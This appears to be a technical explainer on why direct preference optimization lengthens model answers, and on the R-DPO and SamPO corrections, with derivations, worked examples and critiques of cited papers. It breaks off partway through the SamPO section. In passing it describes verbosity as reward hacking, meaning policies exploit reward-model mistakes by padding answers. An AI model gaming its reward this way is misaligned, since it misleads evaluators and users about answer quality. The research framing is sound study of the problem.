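# Length penalties and length-debiased log-ratios in direct preference optimization

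## What is DPO, and why does it make answers longer?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers, shifting it towards the kind of answer that people (or models standing in for people) preferred. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of open models quickly adopted it. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon et al., 2024) reported that nine of the top ten models on the Hugging Face leaderboard of open models had used DPO at some stage of training.

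Models often write longer answers after DPO, and the extra length does not always make the answers better. Several methods correct for this in the training loss. R-DPO adds a penalty for each token, SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, LD-DPO discounts the part of the longer answer beyond the length of the shorter one, and BA-DPO learns its correction from the data. These methods reflect different views of what causes the lengthening.

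### From preference pairs to a loss

The training data consist of preference pairs. A pair holds a prompt x and two answers to it, the chosen answer, which the annotator preferred, and the rejected one. To learn from such pairs one needs a model of how preferences arise, and DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden score, the reward r, and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

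σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability that it is preferred is 0.73. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

RLHF in its older form has two steps. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to find a policy π (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers) that makes this quantity as large as possible:

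average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that divergence. With a large β, the best policy stays close to the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

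The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer y and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice, and the contribution of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues was to get rid of it. They solved the equation for the reward:

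r(x,y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, which both answers in a pair share, so its term cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses. We can then replace π_opt with the model being trained and fit that model directly to the pairs, without a reward model and without sampling answers during training.

Three quantities come out of this derivation. The sequence log-ratio of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. β times that number is the answer's implicit reward. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, and the DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(margin). Its gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters (with the sign reversed), is

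−β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is the gradient weight, which sets how strongly a pair moves the model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight then falls towards 0 for pairs the model has learned to separate and rises towards 1 for pairs it puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found in their experiments that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

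### The log-ratio as a sum over tokens

Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The sequence log-ratio is therefore also a sum, with one term per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the margin in this form and points out that every token of both answers enters the sum and receives gradient. *From r to Q* (2024) provides the theory behind this token-by-token reading by recasting DPO as a problem of choosing one token after another.

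A single invented pair shows how the pieces fit. Let β be 0.1.

| Part of the pair | Tokens | Log-ratio per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, first 100 tokens | 100 | +0.02 | +2 |
| Chosen answer, remaining tokens | 200 | +0.005 | +1 |
| Rejected answer | 100 | −0.01 | −1 |

The sequence log-ratios are +3 and −1, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.1, and the margin is 0.4. That gives a loss of 0.51 and a gradient weight of 0.40. The last 200 tokens make up two thirds of the chosen answer but supply only 0.1 of the margin, or a quarter of it. Some measurements support this taper. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three instruction-tuned models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo families, with their DPO-trained versions. The divergence was largest at the early tokens and declined gradually after that.

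KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of the log-ratio over answers sampled from the trained model, and it can never be negative. Some papers also call the log-ratio of a single answer a KL divergence, including *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SamPO. But a single answer's log-ratio can be negative, as the rejected answer's −1 shows. Averaged over answers from the reference model, the log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to explain the common observation that the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers both fall during training. So the log-ratio tends to drift upwards along text that the trained model writes and downwards along text that the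 reference model writes, and much of the argument about length depends on that direction.

### Longer chosen answers in the data

The oldest explanation is that annotators tend to favour longer answers, and the model learns this from the preference pairs. Park and colleagues measured the lengths in two standard datasets, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. In HH the chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. The chosen answers are thus only about 5% longer in HH and 8% longer in TL;DR. The HH gap is also tiny compared with the standard deviation, which is over 70 tokens for both chosen and rejected answers.

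The effect on the model was far larger. Park and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on each dataset at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each resulting model. These answers were longer on average than both the chosen and the rejected answers, about twice as long by the researchers' account, and a smaller β made them longer still. On HH at β = 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the fine-tuned model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

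One might conclude that a 5% gap cannot produce a doubling and that the data are off the hook. But DPO does not imitate the chosen answers, and a rough calculation (not one that Park and colleagues make) shows how far a small gap can go. Suppose that both answers in a pair come from the reference model and that annotators care about length alone, with a small reward c for each token. Write s² for the variance of answer length on a given prompt. To a first approximation:

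- chosen answers exceed rejected ones by c · s² tokens on average;
- the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(c · length / β), which raises the average length by (c/β) · s² tokens.

The policy's answers therefore lengthen by the length gap in the data divided by β. At β = 0.1, the increase would be ten times the gap. Answers would gain 39 tokens on HH, making them about 1.5 times as long as those in the data, and 27 tokens on TL;DR, making them about 1.75 times as long.

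The assumptions are crude, since annotators care about more than length, the approximation gets worse as the shift grows, and no training run reaches the optimum exactly. Still, the estimate is close to the observed doubling and changes with β in the right direction. If the preference pairs favour longer answers even slightly, the optimal policy under the KL-constrained objective produces answers longer than is typical of the dataset, so Park and colleagues' finding of such answers is not evidence against the data explanation.

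Later work has mostly repeated the explanation. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) attributes long answers to a correlation between length and reward in the preference data, though it also notes that other studies point to the optimization itself as a possible cause. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the same explanation without a new test. Shao and colleagues also accept a version of it, but they add a new measurement that is relevant to the token sum.

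### More tokens, more terms in the sum

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO would favor long answers even if the preference labels were unbiased. If the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, its log-ratio has more terms, so the pair gets an "overestimated" reward and contributes more to the gradient. A pair with a short chosen answer gets an underestimated reward and contributes less, so the model learns mostly from long chosen answers.

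Both steps need checking. Extra tokens raise the margin only if their log-ratios are positive. In the example pair they are, and the last 200 tokens lift the margin from 0.3 to 0.4. But a larger margin does not strengthen the gradient weight. The weight is σ(−margin), in Lu and colleagues' own equations as in the original ones, and here it *drops* from 0.43 to 0.40. What survives of the argument is the bracket in the gradient, where the chosen answer contributes 300 token terms and the rejected answer 100. That is a real dependence on length. It has no direction of its own, though: a long rejected answer brings just as many extra terms, all pushing its tokens down. If long answers lost as often as they won, it is hard to see why the extra terms should favour length overall, unless pushing long answers up does more to length than pushing them down. The token sum looks more like an amplifier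 of a lean in the data than a separate source of one. (Lu and colleagues probed the point with training runs on long-chosen and short-chosen pairs, which belong with SamPO.)

The measurement by Shao and colleagues conflicts with the word "overestimated". They sorted 1,000 random pairs by the difference in length between the two answers and found that the DPO loss was large where the chosen answer was longer and small where it was shorter. A larger loss means a smaller margin, as expected if log-ratios are mostly negative, which they often become during training. Suppose that every token of the chosen answer in the example has a log-ratio of −0.005 instead, and the rejected answer stays the same. Per token, the chosen answer has now lost half as much log-probability as the rejected one. But summed over its 300 tokens, its log-ratio is −1.5 against −1 for the rejected answer, so the margin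 is −0.05 and the gradient weight rises to 0.51. The pair looks wrongly ordered only because the better answer is longer, and the gradient keeps pushing its margin up. Shao and colleagues conclude, as Lu and colleagues do, that DPO gives more weight to pairs with long chosen answers, but their explanation agrees with the gradient formula.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LD-DPO, starts from the probability of an answer rather than its logarithm. This probability is a product of numbers below one, so it shrinks rapidly as the answer gets longer. The paper differentiates the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and finds that each derivative is inversely proportional to the corresponding probability. A long chosen answer would then get a much stronger upward push because it is improbable. The paper also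 argues that suppressing a long rejected answer does not by itself make the short chosen one more likely, so it does not offset the upward push on long chosen answers.

The algebra is correct, but training adjusts the model's parameters, not an answer's probability directly. By the chain rule, the derivative is multiplied by the gradient of the probability, which equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the small probability cancels. Both answers then carry the same factor, β · σ(−margin), as in the formula Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues gave in 2023. The remaining length dependence again comes from the number of token terms. The asymmetry is the more interesting claim because it would give the token sum a direction it otherwise lacks, but Liu and colleagues assert it without deriving it.

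Two recent papers restate the token-sum idea. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) says the log-ratio's tendency to increase with answer length is a known issue, and gives it as the reason for a variant that divides by length. This is too strong as a general claim, because log-ratios are often negative. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives a family of losses in which one can choose how to measure an answer's length. Ordinary DPO is the member that assigns every answer a length of one, however many tokens it has. This shows where the loss leaves out length, but does not establish that the omission makes answers longer.

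### Rewards beyond the lengths in the data

Park and colleagues favoured a third explanation. In RLHF, a policy can produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data and exploit the reward model's mistakes on them. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward could have a similar problem with unfamiliar answers.

They computed the reward for models trained at β = 0.1, some of them with R-DPO's length penalty, and compared it with answer length. On the chosen and rejected answers in the training data, they found little or no correlation, or a negative one where the penalty was strong. On answers the trained models had written themselves, a linear fit on length accounted for 30 to 46% of the variance in the reward. They interpret this to mean that the learned reward is nearly neutral on length within the training data but extrapolates to a strong length bias outside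 it.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression in their 2024 scaling study, on held-out TL;DR prompts with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Three of them had also worked on the earlier paper, so this is more an extension of that work than an independent check. Length explained much more of the variance in the log-ratio in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more in models that had moved less from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues propose that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move, relies on simple features of the data, such as length. However, length explaining more of the variance does not mean that answers grow more. Models stay closest to the reference at a large β, and Park and colleagues found that answers grew least in those models.

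The same study explains why a DPO model can come to favor answers unlike those in its training data. The loss compares only answers in the data and only loosely determines the probability of all others. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and one annotator prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that puts all of it on the third answer, which was in neither comparison. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair and a small recurrent network, DPO and two related losses moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. This doesn't explain why the probability would go to long answers in particular, which requires the hypothesis about simple features.

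There are two reasons for caution about the 30 to 46%. First, the implicit reward is the policy's own log-ratio, so finding that it favours long answers is close to restating that the policy has become more likely to write them. The regression therefore describes the lengthening better than it explains it. Second, the log-ratio drifts upward along text the trained model wrote itself. The expected log-ratio of each next token, given the text so far, is a KL divergence and cannot be negative. These terms add up, so longer answers will tend to have higher implicit rewards even in a model that learned nothing about length. This drift probably explains some of the correlation. Scoring long answers written by another model would separate the drift from a learned preference for length. The absence of the correlation in the training data does not settle the question, because the drift there is downward.

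### Runs in which DPO shortens answers

DPO often makes answers longer, but not always. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, DPO shortened a supervised fine-tuned model's answers from 1,254 to 921 tokens per answer, and an instruction-tuned model's from 580 to 533. The win rate against GPT-4 rose in both cases, from about 10% to 39% and from 38% to 54%, so the shorter answers don't reflect a loss of quality.

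The loss alone cannot explain why answers doubled in length in one of these experiments and shrank by a quarter in another, because the sum over tokens and the loosely determined probabilities are present in every DPO run. Part of the cause must be something that differs between the runs, whether the preference pairs, the starting model or the test prompts. The form of the loss still makes a large difference. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, CPO, a preference loss that uses no reference model, increased answer length to 1,588 tokens.

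## How does a length penalty inside the DPO margin work?

Park and colleagues introduced R-DPO (regularized DPO) in the same paper as their measurements of lengthening. The method does not depend on knowing why DPO lengthens answers. The developer picks a length coefficient, α, and the training objective subtracts α from an answer's reward for every token in the answer.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation repeats the one for DPO with a single change at the start. Write |y| for the number of tokens in answer y. The policy should now make this quantity as large as possible:

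average of (r(x,y) − α · |y|) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

r is still the hidden reward behind the annotators' choices, so if they prefer long answers, r includes that preference. The developer adds the penalty, which played no part in the annotators' comparisons.

Since r − α · |y| is a reward like any other, the exact solution carries over:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − α · |y|)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

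r(x,y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x) + α · |y|

The penalty has moved to the other side of the equation, and its sign has flipped. Z(x) has a new value but still depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we put the two rewards into the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is

margin = β · (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) + α · (chosen length − rejected length)

The loss is still −log σ(margin), and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. The extra term requires only two token counts, so it adds almost no computation to training.

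Because none of these steps relies on a special property of length, one could subtract some other function of the answer from the reward, as Park and colleagues point out. The margin would then include the difference in that function between the chosen and rejected answers.

The idea also has forerunners. In RLHF with a separate reward model, *ODIN* describes verbosity as the most common form of reward hacking in practice, and it tries to separate quality from length during reward-model training. Singhal and colleagues studied the correlation between length and reward in RLHF in 2023 and proposed several heuristic remedies. MODPO, a 2023 extension of DPO to several objectives, came closest to the R-DPO loss. Its general margin term can include any second objective. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), several of whom also wrote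 MODPO, describe R-DPO as a more specific loss of the same kind. Park and colleagues added the specific case of length and tested it in experiments.

### Why the penalty has a plus sign

The length term raises the margin when the chosen answer is longer, even though its purpose is to discourage length. This is correct because the margin has to predict what the annotators chose, and they judged by r, without the penalty. The policy's implicit reward now stands for r − α · |y|, up to a constant for each prompt, so the margin adds α · |y| back to recover the annotators' reward.

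*SimPO* (2024), which introduced a preference loss with a constant offset in the margin, notes that such an offset is called home advantage in Bradley-Terry models. In sports, a home win is weaker evidence of a team's strength than an away win. R-DPO treats the longer answer as the home team, with an advantage of α for each extra token, so a long answer's win over a short one is weaker evidence of its quality than a short answer's win over a long one.

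The lengths of the two responses don't depend on the model's parameters, so the length term drops out of the bracket in the gradient formula and appears only in the gradient weight, σ(−margin). The penalty therefore changes how strongly each pair moves the model, but not in which direction.

In the example pair from the previous section, the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected answer has 100, and the DPO margin is 0.4 at β = 0.1.

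| Length coefficient α | Added to the margin | Margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10.4 | 0.00003 |

At α = 0.01 the pair has about a fifth of its former influence, and at 0.05 training all but ignores it.

At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so a pair's weight depends only on the difference in length between its two answers. With α = 0.01, the weight is 0.88 if the chosen answer is 200 tokens shorter than the rejected one and 0.12 if it is 200 tokens longer. Under DPO both pairs would have a weight of 0.5. Park and colleagues describe the term as an extra learning rate for each example that changes in proportion to the difference in length, though the relationship isn't strictly proportional because the difference passes through a sigmoid. The weight can at most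 double, from 0.5 to 1, when the chosen answer is shorter, but it can shrink almost to zero when the chosen answer is longer.

R-DPO can make the model favour short answers that annotators liked less, even though no single pair pushes its chosen answer down relative to the rejected one. This happens when the pairs that favour the shorter answer outweigh those that favour the longer one. Suppose that 100 annotators compare the same two answers, one of them 200 tokens longer, and 60 prefer the longer one. Under DPO, the preferences for the longer answer start with a total gradient weight of 60 × 0.5 = 30 and those for the shorter one with 40 × 0.5 = 20, so the longer answer gains. Under R-DPO with α = 0.01, the starting totals are about 7 and 35, so the shorter answer gains until the log-ratio part of the margin (longer minus shorter) has fallen to about −1.6. The length term adds 2, which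 brings the total margin to 0.4, and σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60, the share of annotators who preferred the longer answer.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues use this end point to explain the plus sign. Whatever α is, the whole margin has to fit the same annotators' reward once training has converged. If the length term supplies part of the margin, the log-ratio part must be smaller by that amount. The explanation based on gradient weights describes the same process during training.

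The coefficient α sets how often a longer answer must win comparisons for the optimal policy to keep the two answers' odds the same as in the reference model. With α = 0.01, an answer that is 200 tokens longer must win 88% of the comparisons. The figure is 73% for 100 extra tokens and 55% for 20.

### A minus sign would reward length

If the length term had a minus sign, the loss would correspond to an objective that adds α · |y| to the reward, so the method would encourage longer answers instead of discouraging them. The example pair at α = 0.01 would have a margin of −1.6 and a gradient weight of 0.83, ten times the correct weight. Training would concentrate on pairs in which the longer answer won.

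The sign of the length term is easy to get wrong, and at least one broad survey does so. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) start from the correct objective, which subtracts α · |y|, but they leave the length term negative when they solve for the reward. They carry the minus sign into the loss and explain that the gradient grows when the preferred answer is longer, which is the reverse of what Park and colleagues derived. Reading the left-hand side of the reward formula as the penalized reward, r − α · |y|, doesn't fix the error, because the right-hand side should then have no length term.

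Other restatements correctly use a plus sign, including the table of objectives in *SimPO* and the loss used by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model in repeated rounds with α = 0.02. After the first round, they generated new pairs from the model itself.

Anyone who implements R-DPO can check the sign of the length penalty before the first update. The trained model still equals the reference model then, so the gradient weight should be above 0.5 for every pair whose chosen answer is shorter.

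### The ratio of α to β

The formula for the optimal policy shows how strong a given penalty is. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the odds of A against B are

[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β) · exp(−α · (|A| − |B|)/β)

The first two factors are the ones in ordinary DPO. The third is new, and it multiplies the odds by exp(−α/β) for each token by which A is longer. What matters for the optimal policy is therefore the ratio of α to β. The same α of 0.01 gives very different penalties at the three values of β that Park and colleagues tried:

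| β | Factor for one extra token | Factor for 20 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

At the start of training, the gradient weights depend on α and the lengths but not on β. Halving β while leaving α unchanged therefore keeps the initial weights the same but doubles the penalty in the log-odds of the policy that training moves towards.

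A small β also magnifies the effect of the annotators' preference for longer answers, which can cancel the effect of the penalty. The rough calculation in the previous section assumed that annotators care only about length and reward each token by a small amount c. The penalty changes the net reward per token to c − α, so average answer length changes by approximately ((c − α)/β) · s² tokens, where s² is the variance of answer length on a given prompt. The lengthening disappears at α = c for every β, and if α is larger than c, the optimal policy writes shorter answers than the reference model.

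### The experiments on dialogue and summaries

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO with the same model, datasets and β values that they had used to measure the lengthening. At each β they compared ordinary DPO with two settings of the penalty. GPT-4 judged each model's answers to 256 held-out prompts against the dataset's chosen answers, in random order.

The paper reports its penalties inconsistently. For HH, the sweep uses α = 0.005 and 0.01. For TL;DR, the description of the sweep gives 0.2 and 0.5, but the passage on the length histograms gives 0.05, and an appendix figure covering the sweep lists 0.02 and 0.05. The smaller pair is almost certainly right, because at α = 0.5 and β = 0.05 every extra token would divide an answer's odds by about 22,000, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary summaries the models wrote. The text also refers to results at β = 0.01, which isn't in the sweep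 and is probably a typo for 0.1. The paper names two versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

The penalty shortened answers considerably on both datasets. Penalized models still wrote slightly longer answers than the supervised fine-tuned model they started from, but the gap was much smaller than for DPO models, and they no longer produced answers far longer than those in the data.

With β held fixed, the win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, and neither change was statistically significant. With 256 comparisons, the 90% interval around a 50% win rate is about ±5 points, so the experiment could not have detected a small loss of quality. But a judge biased towards long answers should have scored the shorter ones lower, so a nearly unchanged win rate is a fairly good result for the penalty.

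Park and colleagues found larger gains when they compared models with similar answer lengths. Penalized models with β at 0.05 or 0.1 wrote answers about as long as those of the β = 0.5 models, but their win rates were close to 20 points higher on HH and close to 15 points higher on TL;DR (the paper uses a percent sign, presumably for percentage points). These differences are too large to be sampling noise.

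The models in this comparison differ in both β and α, so the 20-point difference reflects both changes, not the penalty alone. The models represent two ways of keeping answers short. One is to raise β, which holds the model near the reference in every respect and so also blocks improvements unrelated to length. The other is to keep β low and penalize length directly. For a developer who has to stay within a certain answer length, this is the relevant comparison, and it clearly favours the penalty.

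The measurements of KL divergence support this reading. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between answer length and KL divergence from the reference model, so a length penalty is not just another way of penalizing KL divergence. The penalized models at low β had the same average length as the β = 0.5 models but significantly higher KL divergence and higher win rates, and length accounted for less of their divergence. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that several factors drive human preference and that length accounts for only part of the divergence.

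### Training curves over two epochs

DPO's win rate often stops improving within a few hundred gradient steps. Park and colleagues suspected that length was the reason, and trained two models on HH for two passes through the data at β = 0.1, one with ordinary DPO and one with a length penalty of α = 0.1. The ordinary DPO model had its highest win rate within the first tenth of the first pass, when its answers had almost doubled in length. After that, only length and KL divergence increased.

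The penalized model's answers hardly lengthened in the early phase. Its win rate rose steadily throughout, and its KL divergence grew slowly. After two passes it had a higher win rate than the DPO model, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write long answers, which the judge prefers, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. Under this hypothesis, the penalized model has to learn those features because it can't rely on length.

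The curves fit that hypothesis but don't establish it. The DPO model's answers kept getting longer after its win rate peaked. If the judge's bias toward longer answers had produced the early peak, the win rate should have kept rising, unless that bias levels off at some length or the answers were getting worse in other ways. Either is possible, and a length-corrected judge could have distinguished them.

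An α of 0.1 is also ten times the largest value in the HH sweep, and may be another misprint. If it is correct, a difference of only 40 tokens shifts the margin by 4. At the start of training, a pair would then have a weight of 0.02 if its chosen answer is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.98 if it is 40 tokens shorter. The run would therefore train almost entirely on pairs whose chosen answer is shorter. Ordinary DPO on those pairs would have been a useful control, because it would show whether the steady improvement needs the penalty or just the selection of pairs.

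The appendix also prints a few answers, which Park and colleagues picked because GPT-4 preferred the R-DPO answer to the dataset's but did not prefer either of the other two models' answers to it. In one HH dialogue, a user asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The fine-tuned model answers "No." The DPO model's answer rambles through gas stations, driver's manuals and the environment. The R-DPO model gives two relevant sentences, but they include a requirement of 2.5 years of driving experience that looks invented. The penalty removed the padding, but GPT-4's preference evidently did not guarantee accuracy.

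### How far training gets towards the optimal policy

If the implicit reward represents the annotators' reward minus the penalty, as the derivation implies, it should fall with length once the penalty outweighs the annotators' preference for long answers. Park and colleagues found this at strong penalties on the answers in the training data.

The correlation with length stayed positive on answers that the trained models wrote themselves. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reanalyzes these results and reports that length still explains 19 to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward in 11 of the 12 penalized settings, even though the answers had become shorter. This is limited evidence of a remaining length bias, because log-ratios tend to drift upwards along text that a model writes itself, as in ordinary DPO. Some positive correlation would therefore remain even if the penalty had removed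 all preference for length.

The answer lengths are more telling, because they suggest that training stops well short of the optimal policy. According to the rough calculation, a penalized model should write longer answers than the reference model only if α · s² is smaller than the length gap between chosen and rejected answers. On HH that gap is 3.9 tokens. At α = 0.01, the standard deviation of answer length on a single prompt would then have to be below 20 tokens. Across the whole dataset it is over 70. The spread on one prompt must be smaller than that, since different prompts call for answers of different lengths, but probably not by so much. The calculation thus predicts shorter answers than the reference model's, and Park and colleagues found slightly longer ones. (Its agreement with the doubling under ordinary DPO may therefore owe something to luck.)

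A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix shows the same shortfall. Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with model-written answers that GPT ranked. They used β = 0.1 and compared α = 0.05 with ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations.

| Model | Score, out of 10 | Tokens, first turn | Tokens, second turn | Tokens, mean |
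|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuned | 5.92 | 258 | 247 | 252 |
| DPO | 6.48 | 292 | 260 | 276 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.05 | 6.50 | 295 | 243 | 269 |

At the optimum, this penalty would multiply an answer's odds by 0.61 for each extra token, and by less than 0.01 for ten extra tokens. In the actual run, the average answer was 7 tokens shorter than under DPO, which reversed 29% of the lengthening that DPO had caused. All of the reduction came in the second turn, while first-turn answers were 3 tokens longer. The difference in scores is too small to support a conclusion.

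At the optimum, a policy's log-ratios would have to fall by half a unit for each extra token. Over a difference of 100 tokens, that is 50 units, a very large departure from the reference model, and one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.0000005 is unlikely to move the model that far. The ratio α/β therefore shows the direction of a penalty's effect and how settings compare at the optimum, but it does not predict how long a trained model's answers will be. Developers have to find a suitable α by trial, unless they use a method that learns it from the data.

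## How does SamPO equalize the lengths being compared?

SamPO, which Lu and colleagues presented at EMNLP in 2024, changes the two log-ratio sums so that both answers contribute the same number of tokens. Unlike R-DPO, which keeps the original sums and adds a term for length, SamPO has no length coefficient to set.

### The sampling step

For each preference pair, the training code does the following:

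1. It runs the trained model and the reference model over both complete answers and computes the log-ratio of every token.
2. It finds the shared length m, the token count of the shorter answer.
3. It draws m tokens at random from each answer, with equal chances for every token.
4. It adds up the log-ratios of the drawn tokens and uses the two sums in place of the sequence log-ratios.

The margin is then

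β · (sum over m sampled chosen tokens − sum over m sampled rejected tokens)

and the loss is −log σ(margin), as before. If the code never draws the same token twice, which is the natural reading of "down-sampling", the shorter answer keeps all its tokens. Only the longer one loses some. In the running example, with a chosen answer of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100, the draw keeps a third of the chosen answer. When both answers have the same length, nothing is left out and SamPO is identical to DPO.

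Each sampled token's probability still depends on all the text before it, including tokens left out of the sample. Both models must therefore process the full answers, so SamPO saves no computation. Lu and colleagues report that sampling adds a little to the training time.

Sampling also removes tokens from the gradient. In the appendix to the paper, Lu and colleagues derive the bracket in the gradient formula for SamPO, and it contains only the sampled tokens:

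[∇ sum of log π over sampled chosen tokens − ∇ sum of log π over sampled rejected tokens]

For the example pair, DPO pushes up the probabilities of 300 tokens and pushes down those of 100, while SamPO pushes 100 up and 100 down. The other 200 tokens of the chosen answer have no direct effect on that update. SamPO draws a new sample on each pass through the data, but after three passes, the number Lu and colleagues used for their larger models, it would still have missed about 30% of the chosen answer's tokens.

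### Length averaging plus noise

A random sample of m tokens has, on average, m times the mean log-ratio of the whole answer. The expected margin is therefore

β · m · (mean log-ratio of chosen − mean log-ratio of rejected)

In the example, the chosen answer's log-ratio of +3 over 300 tokens averages 0.01 per token, and the rejected answer's averages −0.01. With β = 0.1 and m = 100, the expected margin is 0.2, half of DPO's 0.4, so the gradient weight rises from 0.40 to 0.45.

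SamPO is thus a form of length averaging. It compares the mean log-ratios of the two answers and multiplies the difference by the shared length, which keeps the margin on a scale similar to DPO's. (SimPO also averages over tokens, but it does without a reference model.)

The draw adds noise around this expected value. If the token log-ratios in the longer answer have a standard deviation of s, and T is its length, the margin has a standard deviation of about

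β · s · √(m · (1 − m/T))

This comes to only 0.006 in the example, because the invented log-ratios hardly vary. With s = 0.1 it would be 0.08, and with s = 0.5 it would be 0.41, twice the expected margin. A single pair can therefore appear in the wrong order by chance. Over many pairs the noise mostly averages out, but because the loss curve is convex, it still raises the average loss a little, by at most an eighth of the margin's variance. This slightly pushes training towards more even log-ratios within a long answer, but not towards better answers.

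The derivation behind DPO no longer applies exactly to SamPO, because the −log Z(x) terms in the two log-ratios no longer cancel. In expectation, SamPO multiplies the longer answer's log-ratio by m/T, here one third, and leaves the shorter answer's unchanged, so two thirds of one −log Z(x) term remains. Lu and colleagues modify the DPO loss but don't derive the policy that SamPO training should approach.

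Second, averaging reduces a long answer's contribution when its log-ratios taper off. In the example, the first 100 chosen tokens have a mean log-ratio of 0.02, but the mean over all 300 is only 0.01. Comparing just the first 100 tokens of each answer would give a margin of 0.3, while SamPO's expected margin is 0.2. The margin shrinks because the long answer continued, even though its later tokens also have positive log-ratios. This probably happens in real pairs too, since Shao and colleagues measured such a taper.

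### The claim about overestimated rewards

Lu and colleagues justify SamPO by arguing that a long chosen answer gets an overestimated reward and therefore dominates training. But a larger margin lowers the gradient weight (see the first section), which the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes as σ(rejected reward − chosen reward).

The argument may stem from an error about the gradient. In the main text of their December 2024 version, Lu and colleagues give the correct weight, β · σ(−margin), but shortly afterwards they describe the margin itself as the weight, and a formula in the appendix also multiplies the bracket by the margin. Under that formula, pairs with large margins would indeed move the model most. The formula can't be right, though, because every log-ratio and every margin is zero before the first update, so the gradient would also be zero and training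 could never begin.

At the first update, DPO and SamPO both give every pair a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, whatever the lengths of the answers, and no reward is overestimated yet. Their updates still differ, because DPO sums the gradients of all tokens and SamPO sums the gradients of equal numbers of tokens from each answer. Any effect of length at this point must therefore come from the number of token gradients.

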